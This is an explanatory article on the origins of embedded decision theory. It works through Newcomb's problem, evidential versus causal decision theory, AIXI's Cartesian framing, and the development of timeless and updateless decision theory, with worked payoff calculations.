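# How Newcomb-problem decision theory and the critique of AIXI merged into embedded decision theory

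## Background: Newcomb's problem, AIXI and two ways to evaluate an action

Embedded decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the agent is a physical part of the world it is choosing about. Most decision theory can ignore that fact. The theorist lists the available actions, assigns probabilities and values to the possible outcomes of each, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those values. Ignoring it causes problems when the world contains something that has studied the agent or runs the same program, because the agent's choice is then correlated with facts that the choice does not cause.

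Embedded decision theory grew out of two lines of work. One began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor that philosophers have argued over since 1969. The other began with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, and with the complaint that AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), which two MIRI researchers first posted in 2018, treated the two difficulties as parts of one problem.

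### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The problem is hard because a predictor has already forecast the choice and set the opaque box's contents accordingly. She put in the million if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time and has since left.

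| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to compare the options is to treat the choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Given that the agent takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the average payout is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the box is full only in the 1% of cases where the predictor was wrong, so the average payout is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, far less than for one-boxing.

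Someone else might reason that the predictor has already left, so the contents of the opaque box are fixed. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that its entry in the lower row of the table is the larger one in both columns.

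Both calculations use the same payoffs and averaging rule. They differ in whether the probability of a full box changes when the agent considers a different action. The 99% figure matters little, because with these payoffs the news calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue on this ground that problems with the same structure are fairly common, since employers guess how trustworthy employees are and do somewhat better than chance. A predictor that could read an AI system's source code might be much more accurate.

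### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph makes the disagreement exact. In such a graph an arrow from one item to another means that the one helps to determine the other. Everitt, Leike and Hutter need only three items:

```
        s   (hidden state)
       ↙ ↘
      a → e
 (action)  (percept)
```

The percept e is whatever the agent observes or receives after acting. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state s covers the agent's own make-up, the forecast that the predictor based on it, and the resulting contents of the box. An arrow runs from s to a because the make-up that the predictor studied also produces the choice. The payout depends on what is in the box and on which boxes the agent takes, hence the two arrows into e. The joint probability splits up along the arrows:

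$$P(s,a,e) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

To condition on an action is to suppose that one has learned of it, and to reason from it in every direction, including backwards up the arrow from a to s. To intervene on an action is to reach into the graph from outside, set a by hand, and erase the arrow coming into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out the mathematics, writes this as do(a). The factor P(a | s) drops out. Whatever lies downstream of the action still responds to it, and everything else keeps the probability it had. For the percept this gives two formulas:

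$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The two evaluations differ only in the last factor. Suppose the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and believes that agents facing a full box take one box 99% of the time and agents facing an empty one do so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99, which gives the $990,000. Intervening leaves the probability at 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

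Each operation has a theory built on it. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, tells an agent to take the action that would be the best news, which it computes by conditioning. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to take the action with the best effects, which it computes by intervening. CDT grew directly out of Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker proposed to David Lewis that a deliberator should use the probability of a subjunctive statement of the form "if the agent were to do this, that would be the case." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and distinguished CDT from EDT. Pearl's graphs came later, as one convenient way to make such statements precise.

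People who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up rich, which seems to favour conditioning on the action, but the same graph also fits cases where conditioning looks foolish. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and gives them unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is pleasant and infects nobody, but people who pet kittens are more likely to be infected, so an agent who conditions will decline to pet one. Yudkowsky and Soares use an older version, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and show that it has the same probability table as Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. EDT uses only the table, so it has to treat the two problems alike. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which says that the agent can notice her own craving, and that the act then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. This version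 of EDT recommends smoking, but it also recommends taking both boxes, so it loses EDT's original answer to Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theorists have to explain why their agents end up with less money than one-boxers. Their usual answer is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds $1,000 would have found nothing if she had taken only one box. Some agree that it would be rational to become disposed to one-box before the predictor arrives, but still hold that one-boxing itself is a mistake. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of the 931 respondents favored two boxes, 21.3% favored one, and nearly half favored neither.

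A copy of the agent can also take the predictor's place. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does but is in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent's payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the predictor expected one box". Lewis made this point in 1979. Problems in which something else in the world predicts, copies or resembles the agent's decision process are now called Newcomblike. They are realistic for software, because anyone can run the same program twice.

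### The AIXI formula

AIXI comes from a different corner of research. Hutter wanted a definition of the best possible learning agent, one that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and learns to collect reward in any of them. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward, and so on up to a last cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. It is easier to read in two, with the percept eₜ standing for the observation and the reward rₜ of cycle t together:

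$$W(a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big]\, W(a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m})$$

The first line computes a weight W for every possible history of actions and percepts from cycle 1 to cycle m. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more. U is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and it runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ to print a list of observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards in the history being weighted. The first part of that history has already happened, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs that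 would have printed a different past.

The square bracket in the second line adds up the reward still to come. Before the bracket, the formula alternates between maximizing over the agent's next action and averaging over the environment's possible responses. A chess program searches a tree of moves in much the same way, except that it assumes the worst reply instead of averaging over the possible ones.

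No computer can carry out this calculation in full, and Hutter offered it as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. AIXI is optimal only on average, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. No other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity in this way, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

### Actions as free inputs

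AIXI's sum over programs derives from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which also weights programs by length but has no actions. In Solomonoff's theory, a program takes no input and prints the entire sequence of data by itself. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI's sum as Solomonoff's distribution generalized "by including actions". Hutter made the actions an input to the programs. If the programs had instead printed the actions along with the observations, the agent would have assigned probabilities to its own behaviour as well.

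Suppose AIXI acts for only one cycle and must choose between one box and two. To score one-boxing, the formula runs every surviving program on the input "one" and averages the rewards using the programs' weights. To score two-boxing, it runs the same programs with the same weights on the input "two". If the program q replaces the hidden state s in the earlier formulas, AIXI's average has the form of the intervening formula, with P(q) as its last factor. Conditioning would require P(q | a), the probability of an environment given the action, which AIXI does not define because none of its programs assigns a probability to what AIXI will do. AIXI also doesn't need a do-operator, which erases an arrow into the action, because its model has no such arrow.

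Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mark the difference in their notation. They write ν(e || a) for the probability that environment ν produces percepts e when the agent supplies actions a. The double bar distinguishes this from an ordinary conditional probability, because it need not come from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. For example, if an environment returns the same percept whatever the agent does, that percept has probability 1 for each action. With two possible actions, these values add up to 2, so they can't be probabilities of whole histories, which can't sum to more than 1.

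No environment in AIXI's collection can contain AIXI, because the environments are computable and AIXI is not. An environment can respond only to AIXI's actions up to and including the current one. For example, it might see AIXI one-box nine times in a row and bet on a tenth. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, states the restriction formally: given the past and the current action, the environment's output cannot depend on the agent's policy (its full plan for what to do in every situation) or on the probabilities the agent assigns to its own actions. He gives an example of a game this rules out. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to picking each of n boxes, and puts the prize in a box whose probability is at most 1/n. However the agent decides, it must expect with probability at least 1 − 1/n to pick a box that it will regard as a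 bad choice. AIXI avoids this result only because its framework cannot represent the game.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes "extended" environments, which receive the agent itself as an input and can simulate it. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and pushing it earns 1 point while ignoring it loses 1. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and deducts a point if it would have pushed or awards one if it would not. Always pushing averages −0.5 a turn and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 after 100,000 steps. They had no way to detect that their rewards on turns without a button depended on what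 they would have done with one. The paper also proves that, unlike in AIXI's environments, two agents can act identically in every situation they ever reach and still earn different rewards. This is possible because an extended environment can simulate them in a situation that neither would ever be in.

One way to state Newcomb's problem for AIXI is to write the contents of the box into the environment program, with the box full in some programs and empty in others. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more under every program, so AIXI takes both boxes. Another way is to write a program that reads the current action and prints $1,000,000 for "one" and $1,000 for "two". The framework permits this because the action comes before the percept in every cycle, and AIXI would take one box if it gave such a program most of the weight. Over many rounds with a reliable predictor, the record would presumably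 favour programs of this kind. But they describe a machine that fills the box after observing the agent's action, so they contain no predictor.

Newcomb's problem can be written down formally. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues concede in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a predictor with a fixed accuracy fits into the ordinary models of reinforcement learning, so long as the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. But whoever writes the environment program settles the answer before AIXI computes anything. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about every theory that separates the agent from its environment. Such a theory requires a probability distribution over outcomes for each action, and that distribution is what people dispute in Newcomb's problem.

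Bell and colleagues model a predictor by letting rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. In their scaled-down version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability x, the opaque box holds 10 with probability x and is otherwise empty, and the second box always holds 5. For any fixed x, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. They prove that a broad class of standard learning algorithms, if they keep exploring and settle on a policy at all, can only settle on two-boxing here. These algorithms compare actions while holding the policy fixed, so they repeat the causal theorist's calculation even though nobody programmed it in.

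### Cartesian and embedded agents

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that the mind is a separate substance from the physical world. They liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing him. A Cartesian agent is one that a theorist models as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Terms for this distinction vary. Everitt and colleagues contrast "dualistic" with "physicalistic" models, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write of "decoupled" and embedded agents. Older texts can use "embedded" in a weaker sense. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary computable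 but unknown environment", meaning only that it interacts with one.

The Cartesian picture is harmless for many purposes. Everitt and colleagues call it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, where the board contains no information about the player except its moves. It works poorly when the environment can copy the agent's code or damage the hardware that runs it. Critics later raised the problem of damage against AIXI, using the example of a falling anvil.

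For a Cartesian agent, "if I did otherwise" means running the same function on a different input. An embedded agent has no such function, because its action is a fact about the world, determined by whatever determines the other facts. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Emmy, an agent who can reason about her own decision as part of her world. She will only ever take one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" one that is better than the rest. Conditioning on her possible actions requires her to be unsure which she will take. If she is sure, conditioning on any other action means dividing zero by zero.

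To model an intervention, we have to choose where to cut the graph. If we cut at the movement of her hand, the predictor's forecast stays fixed, as though her hand could go one way while the reasoning that the predictor modelled went the other. If we cut further back, at the reasoning itself, we have to work out what else in the world depends on that reasoning. People who studied predictors and copies ran into the difficulty at this second cut, while critics of AIXI ran into it as soon as they tried to include the agent in the graph at all. Both groups had to ask what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that is part of the world.

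## 2006 to 2010: Timeless decision theory and the agent as a computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) cuts the causal graph at the agent's reasoning, and her physical action follows from that reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, posted an outline of the theory online in August 2009 and argued for it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). An agent following TDT chooses as though she were setting the output of the abstract computation she is running, both for herself and for everything else that runs the same computation.

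### Hofstadter and Drescher

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came close to this idea in his 1983 *Scientific American* column. He considered a prisoner's dilemma among players who are all perfectly rational and know it. The game looks the same to each of them, so they will all make the same choice. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so each player should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality, and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it. Hofstadter had no rule for games between players who reason only partly alike.

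In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the AI researcher Gary Drescher approached the matter through the problem of free will, asking what it could mean to choose in a deterministic universe. He argued that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something her action does not cause, provided it would follow from her acting that way, and he therefore favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's paper cites the book only in a footnote listing other decision theories, so it is hard to tell how much he took from it.

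Drescher also saw that an agent can go wrong when it reasons about what "would follow from" an action. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, quotes Drescher's example of an agent whose actions are worth one point, two points, three points and so on. The agent knows that it always picks the best action available. After working out that the seventh action is worth 7, it considers the sixth and reasons: "If I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best." The inference follows from what the agent knows, but the sixth action is worth 6. An agent that draws every conclusion it can from a supposed action can therefore misjudge that action, so a decision theory has to specify which facts stay fixed. TDT does this using Pearl's method of intervening on a graph.

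### A node for an unfinished calculation

Suppose a factory builds two calculators, sets both to multiply 678 by 987, and ships one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not done the multiplication. She has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability of one half.

In an ordinary causal graph, only the calculators' shared history connects the two screens. The observer already knows that history, so under the graph's rules she must treat the screens as independent. She would then assign a probability of one quarter to seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, which is absurd for two working calculators doing the same multiplication.

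Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow from it to each screen. The node represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something the observer could work out from what she knows but has not computed. If she sees one screen, she learns the answer and can infer what the other shows. Yudkowsky defends the node as a way to get sensible probabilities, and denies that it commits him to abstract numbers that push on physical machines.

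He then treats a decision in the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs as a computer program. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. Andy makes his own choice at 8. An observer could read Andy's whole program at 7 without knowing what he will choose, and still be sure that he and the copy will choose alike. The graph therefore needs a node D for the output of Andy's decision computation:

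```
        D  (output of the decision computation)
       ↙ ↘
forecast   act
     ↓      ↓
contents → payout
```

To decide, the agent takes as given what she knows about her own starting state, removes any arrow into D, sets D to each available action in turn, and recalculates everything downstream. If U(o) is the utility of outcome o, she picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_o U(o)\,P(o \mid do(D = a))$$

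CDT uses the same formula, with the physical act in place of D. Cutting the arrows into D also protects the agent from Drescher's trap, because when she supposes that she picks the sixth action, she can no longer infer anything about the comparison that led her to it. The theory is "timeless" because D has no date. Yudkowsky holds that a choice determines facts without changing them, and that some of those facts may be in the past.

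### Newcomb's problem and the twin

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting D to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it full with probability 0.01. TDT therefore gets the same average payoffs as EDT and takes one box. EDT treats the act as evidence about the forecast, whereas TDT reasons forward from D to both the act and the forecast. CDT sets only the act, which leaves the forecast unchanged, so it takes both boxes.

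Yudkowsky objects that the causal theorist imagines a world she can see is impossible. If the predictor ran an exact copy of Andy, then imagining Andy taking one box while the box stays empty means imagining that one program gives two different outputs on the same input. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, D has an arrow to each player's move, so the two moves always match. Mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection only $1,000, so TDT cooperates.

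The graph can also represent an agent who is unsure whether she faces a twin. Suppose the other player runs the same computation with probability q, and otherwise makes a move that does not depend on D. Cooperating gains the agent $999,000 if she faces a twin and costs her $1,000 if she doesn't. She should cooperate when 999,000q is greater than 1,000(1 − q), or when q is above one in a thousand. Hofstadter's argument covers only the case where q is 1. When q is 0, TDT defects, as CDT does.

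### Why TDT does not abstain in lesion cases

Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum because readers know that smoking causes cancer. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

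Suppose half the population has the gene, and that 90% of those with it chew gum, compared with 10% of those without it. An agent who conditions on chewing raises her probability of having the gene to 0.9 and her risk of death to about 81%. Conditioning on not chewing gives a risk of about 20%, so she abstains and gives up the gum's protection. For a TDT agent, D does not affect the gene, so the gene's probability stays at 0.5 whichever value of D she considers. She chews because her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without.

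Under TDT, she also takes account of any craving for gum before she compares the options, as in the tickle defence. EDT no longer recommends one-boxing when it uses that defence, but TDT still does. An agent can know exactly how a computation starts without knowing how it ends, so D still connects her act to the predictor's forecast after she has learned everything about her own starting state. The theory does not cover an agent who cannot observe her own preferences, as Yudkowsky concedes in his reply to Drescher.

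The correlation might also arise because people with the gene reason differently from people without it. Yudkowsky works through a case in which everyone with the gene runs one decision procedure and everyone without it runs another. An agent with the gene might think, "If I abstained, I would probably lack the gene." But she would be imagining that only her own decision changed, while everyone else running her procedure still chewed gum. If the procedure's output were "abstain", they would all abstain, and abstaining would no longer be evidence of lacking the gene.

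### Facts the agent has already observed

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in a desert. A selfish driver who is good at reading faces will rescue him only if she expects him to reward her when they reach town. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so an agent following CDT or EDT would keep his money. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. A TDT agent pays. His arrival in town depends on D through the driver's forecast, so he recalculates it for each value of D, even though he can see that he has arrived, and finds that if D had been "don't pay", he would still be in the desert.

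TDT refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, she would have given a larger sum to anyone she expected to pay after tails. The coin toss is not downstream of D, so an agent who has seen tails holds that result fixed whichever option it considers. Its calculation therefore leaves out the heads case, the only one in which being willing to pay earns anything, and paying looks like a plain loss. Yet before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be someone who pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov were developing on the same forum, always keeps the heads case in the calculation.

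### What TDT leaves undefined

All of these answers come from a graph that a person has drawn. TDT has no general procedure for drawing the graph, and in particular for deciding which computations share a node.

Identical programs with identical inputs clearly perform the same computation. Yudkowsky extends this to computations that provably give the same answer. The young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one, and a predictor might find a similar shortcut to Andy's decision. Other cases are a matter of judgement. Andy may be in a room with green walls while the predictor simulates him in a room with blue ones. We would expect the two to choose alike, but nobody has proved that they will. One person may ask whether Mary should chew gum and another whether Norman should, and Yudkowsky writes that "in a sense" these are the same computation.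 He offers no measure of how alike two computations have to be, so the theory gives no way to determine q in the twin example.

A predictor who is usually right raises a related difficulty. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, as in the 99% calculation above, because changing Andy's program would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not affect Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool. When A leads to D through B and C, knowing A usually leaves some doubt about D if the links are causes, but settles D at once if they are proofs. Yudkowsky leaves combining the two kinds of uncertainty to later work. In 2009 he had also listed an unsolved question about which agent moves "logically" first when each is reasoning about the other.

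An early objection on the forum was that a designer can sometimes do better by submitting a CDT program than a TDT one. In the example, two programs run TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. A designer submits a third program, and the first two read its code. Two of the three are then chosen at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing which program they face. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If the third program runs CDT, it will defect. A TDT program still cooperates, because it meets the other TDT program half the time and so averages 2.5, compared with 1 for defecting. The CDT program therefore gets 6 when it plays, while a third TDT program would have got only 5.

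Yudkowsky can reply that he claims success only on "decision-determined" problems, where the payoffs depend only on what an agent decides and not on how she decides it. This game doesn't qualify, because the other players respond to the kind of program they face. The reply is fair, but the restriction excludes many encounters between programs that can read each other's code.

Drescher suggested a more basic objection, that TDT assumes the answer it is supposed to deliver. Anyone who links the agent's choice and the forecast to one node, and then sets that node, will of course take one box. Yudkowsky replied with the calculator example, in which the graph gives the wrong probabilities without a shared node. This is a good argument for including the node, but it does not show that an agent should decide by intervening on it. Yudkowsky says in the 2010 paper that someone can accept the diagrams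 and reject the decision rule. His argument for the rule is that agents who follow it end up richer.

TDT also has to consider impossible worlds. Andy's program has only one output, so every other value of D describes something that could not happen. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that a TDT agent does not yet know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible, whereas the causal theorist can see the contradiction in hers. The agent still needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed computation had an output it does not have. TDT gets these from the hand-drawn graph. The 2010 paper postpones the formal algorithm to allow for some extra steps, but never gives it.

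### The stated motives

Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting a new theory is what he calls reflective consistency, which an agent lacks if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm. A self-modifying AI that runs CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor will rewrite itself to take one box, because rewriting itself before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. But Yudkowsky points out in a 2009 reply that a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. would respect predictions that depend on its code after 7 and still ignore those made earlier.

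A second argument against causal decision theory is that its agents would sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor will fill the box after watching the choice, and a 90% chance that the predictor has already acted on an accurate forecast. A causal agent who doesn't know which is the case takes one box, since a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 payout is worth more than $1,000, and she collects the million. If a friend were going to tell her which it was, she would take both boxes whenever the predictor had already acted, and would average only $100,900. She should therefore pay her friend to keep quiet, which Yudkowsky regards as a terrible sign in a decision theory.

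Yudkowsky uses Parfit's traveller to show that the problem does not depend on alien superintelligences, since people read one another's intentions every day. AIXI is not among these motives, and the paper cites nothing by Hutter. Yet the closing section attacks the same picture of an agent that critics would find in AIXI. It rejects any "Cartesian boundary" between the mind and the rest of physics, and suggests that a sceptic drop an anvil on his own skull. Yudkowsky is criticizing Pearl's idea of intervention, which requires someone outside the graph to intervene, because a graph of the whole universe would leave no one outside. He was writing for decision theorists, so his not mentioning AIXI is weak evidence of what else he had in mind, but his case for TDT does not depend on AIXI.

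## 1997 to 2012: Updateless decision theory and what motivated it

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses whatever scores best by its prior (the probabilities it starts with), without first discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. The cryptographer Wei Dai posted the theory in August 2009, a few days before Yudkowsky posted his outline of TDT. Dai had been thinking about related puzzles for twelve years. The earliest involved copies of people and no predictor.

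### Copied people and many universes

In September 1997 Dai described an experiment on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts about future technology. A volunteer takes a sleeping pill, and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of her and wakes the two in identical rooms. If it lands tails, he wakes her alone. Everyone who wakes must say how likely she is to be the clone and how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The original then learns that she is the original, and must give the probability of heads again. Dai saw two possible sets of answers:

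| Question | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Are you the clone? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did the coin land heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Did it land heads, given that you are the original? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Set A assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and splits it evenly between the two people who would then exist. Set B treats the three people who might be waking up as equally likely. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose set A because the volunteer has learned nothing about the coin. Dai (1997), in a reply under the same title, defended set B with a bet. An original who answers 1/3 to the last question, as set A implies, should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. Because the coin is fair and the original faces this bet however it lands, the experimenter makes 75 cents per run on average.

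This puzzle is closely related to Sleeping Beauty, in which the volunteer wakes once or twice with no memory of any earlier waking. Both are problems in anthropic reasoning, the study of what an observer can infer from her existence and from being the particular observer she is.

Dai founded another mailing list, everything-list, in January 1998, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Its members discussed the hypothesis that all possible universes exist, which Dai soon noticed is hard to reconcile with the idea of a choice. The philosopher Bostrom (1998) quotes his argument in *Re: predictions*. We normally take the effects of a choice to be the events that would not have happened without it. But if every universe exists, what the agent does in each is fixed, and there is no other collection of universes in which she does something else. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be another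 collection. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has the same difficulty, which Dai had found without considering a predictor or a learning machine.

His response was to stop asking which copy one is. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagines an oracle, a machine that answers questions in order to promote some goal. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds the instances of itself that are considering the same question. It works out roughly what would happen if all those instances gave each possible answer, then gives the best one. Dai proposed that people do the same. For example, someone deciding whether to bet on a coin she hasn't seen has indistinguishable counterparts in heads worlds and in tails worlds, and she can compare what happens if they all accept the bet with what happens if they all refuse.

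Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that she still needs to know how much weight each kind of world carries. He also remarked that the oracle could never exactly model a system that contained it. Dai replied that anthropic reasoning has no standard of correctness apart from decisions, since the content of a belief doesn't matter if it never affects what anyone does.

### The 2006 proposal

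Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, turned the oracle's method into a general ideal of rational choice. To examine whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, he suggested taking the point of view of a decision maker who is herself a mathematical structure. She would first identify the structure that she is at this moment, then find the larger structures that contain it and decide which of those she cares about. She would deduce what follows from each of her options in each of those structures, and take the option whose consequences she prefers overall. Dai could not see how it would matter to her whether a structure also existed physically. He later called this post a "proto-UDT".

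Brent Meeker, another member of the list, replied within hours that the procedure seemed to assume a dualism, with the agent both inside the structure and outside it, making decisions. Dai answered that he would simply be a structure that cares and decides. He thought it only looks otherwise because an agent can't deduce her own decision in advance and has to make it to find out what it is. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, someone could build an AI that applied the method to itself and did the opposite of the prediction.

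This proves that no such method works for every agent. An ordinary agent, with no rule about defying predictions, may still sometimes foresee what she will do, and if she does, she is back in Emmy's position.

### The world as a program that calls the agent

Dai (2009) wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* for programmers. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he set out to combine ideas from the forum LessWrong with some of his own. Dai has readers imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output, Y. Dai then asks what the consequences would be if S, given X, returned Y rather than something else.

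Some consequences are easy to trace. If another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y and continues from there. Other consequences follow by logic. The choice of Y also affects any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or always gives the first bit of S's output.

The physical universe comes in as one more program, which runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives her a whole list of candidates. The algorithm then has four steps:

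1. The designer supplies a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function U. This function assigns a value to each combination E of complete histories, one history for each program.
2. S receives an input X.
3. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" estimates how likely each combination of histories is if S returns Y on input X.
4. S uses these probabilities to average the utilities for each Y, and returns the Y with the highest average.

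McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote M(X, Y, E) for the probability in step 3, which gives the rule

$$Y^{*} = \arg\max_{Y} \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\,U(E)$$

Instead of a causal graph with a node for her decision, which a TDT agent needs, a UDT agent needs the source code of the world, or at least some beliefs about it. The places where that code calls S serve as the node. This is an improvement when the world contains exact copies of the agent, because a search through the code will find every call to S. It is less of an improvement when a predictor reaches the same answer by a shortcut, because the mathematical intuition then has to detect the connection, and Dai did not say how. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and it became the main subject of work on the theory over the next few years. A second open problem was how to translate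 what we want from the physical world into preferences about how a program runs.

The designer can attach a weight to each world-program if her preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. The weights act as probabilities, although in UDT they are part of the agent's preferences. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every mathematical structure, following the cosmologist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them exist. An agent with that list would try to improve all the parts of mathematics that depend on its output.

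UDT also changes the analysis of the 1997 experiment. Suppose the experimenter offers everyone who wakes a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed heads and loses $1.50 if it landed tails. If S accepts, two people win $1 each after heads, and one person loses $1.50 after tails. An agent who cares about total winnings expects to gain 25 cents and accepts, as someone with the answers in set B would. An agent who cares about the average per person expects to lose 25 cents and refuses, as someone with the answers in set A would. UDT can reach either decision without assigning a probability to being the clone. But it doesn't settle the old dispute, because the designer still has to decide how much each copy counts.

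### Doing without updating

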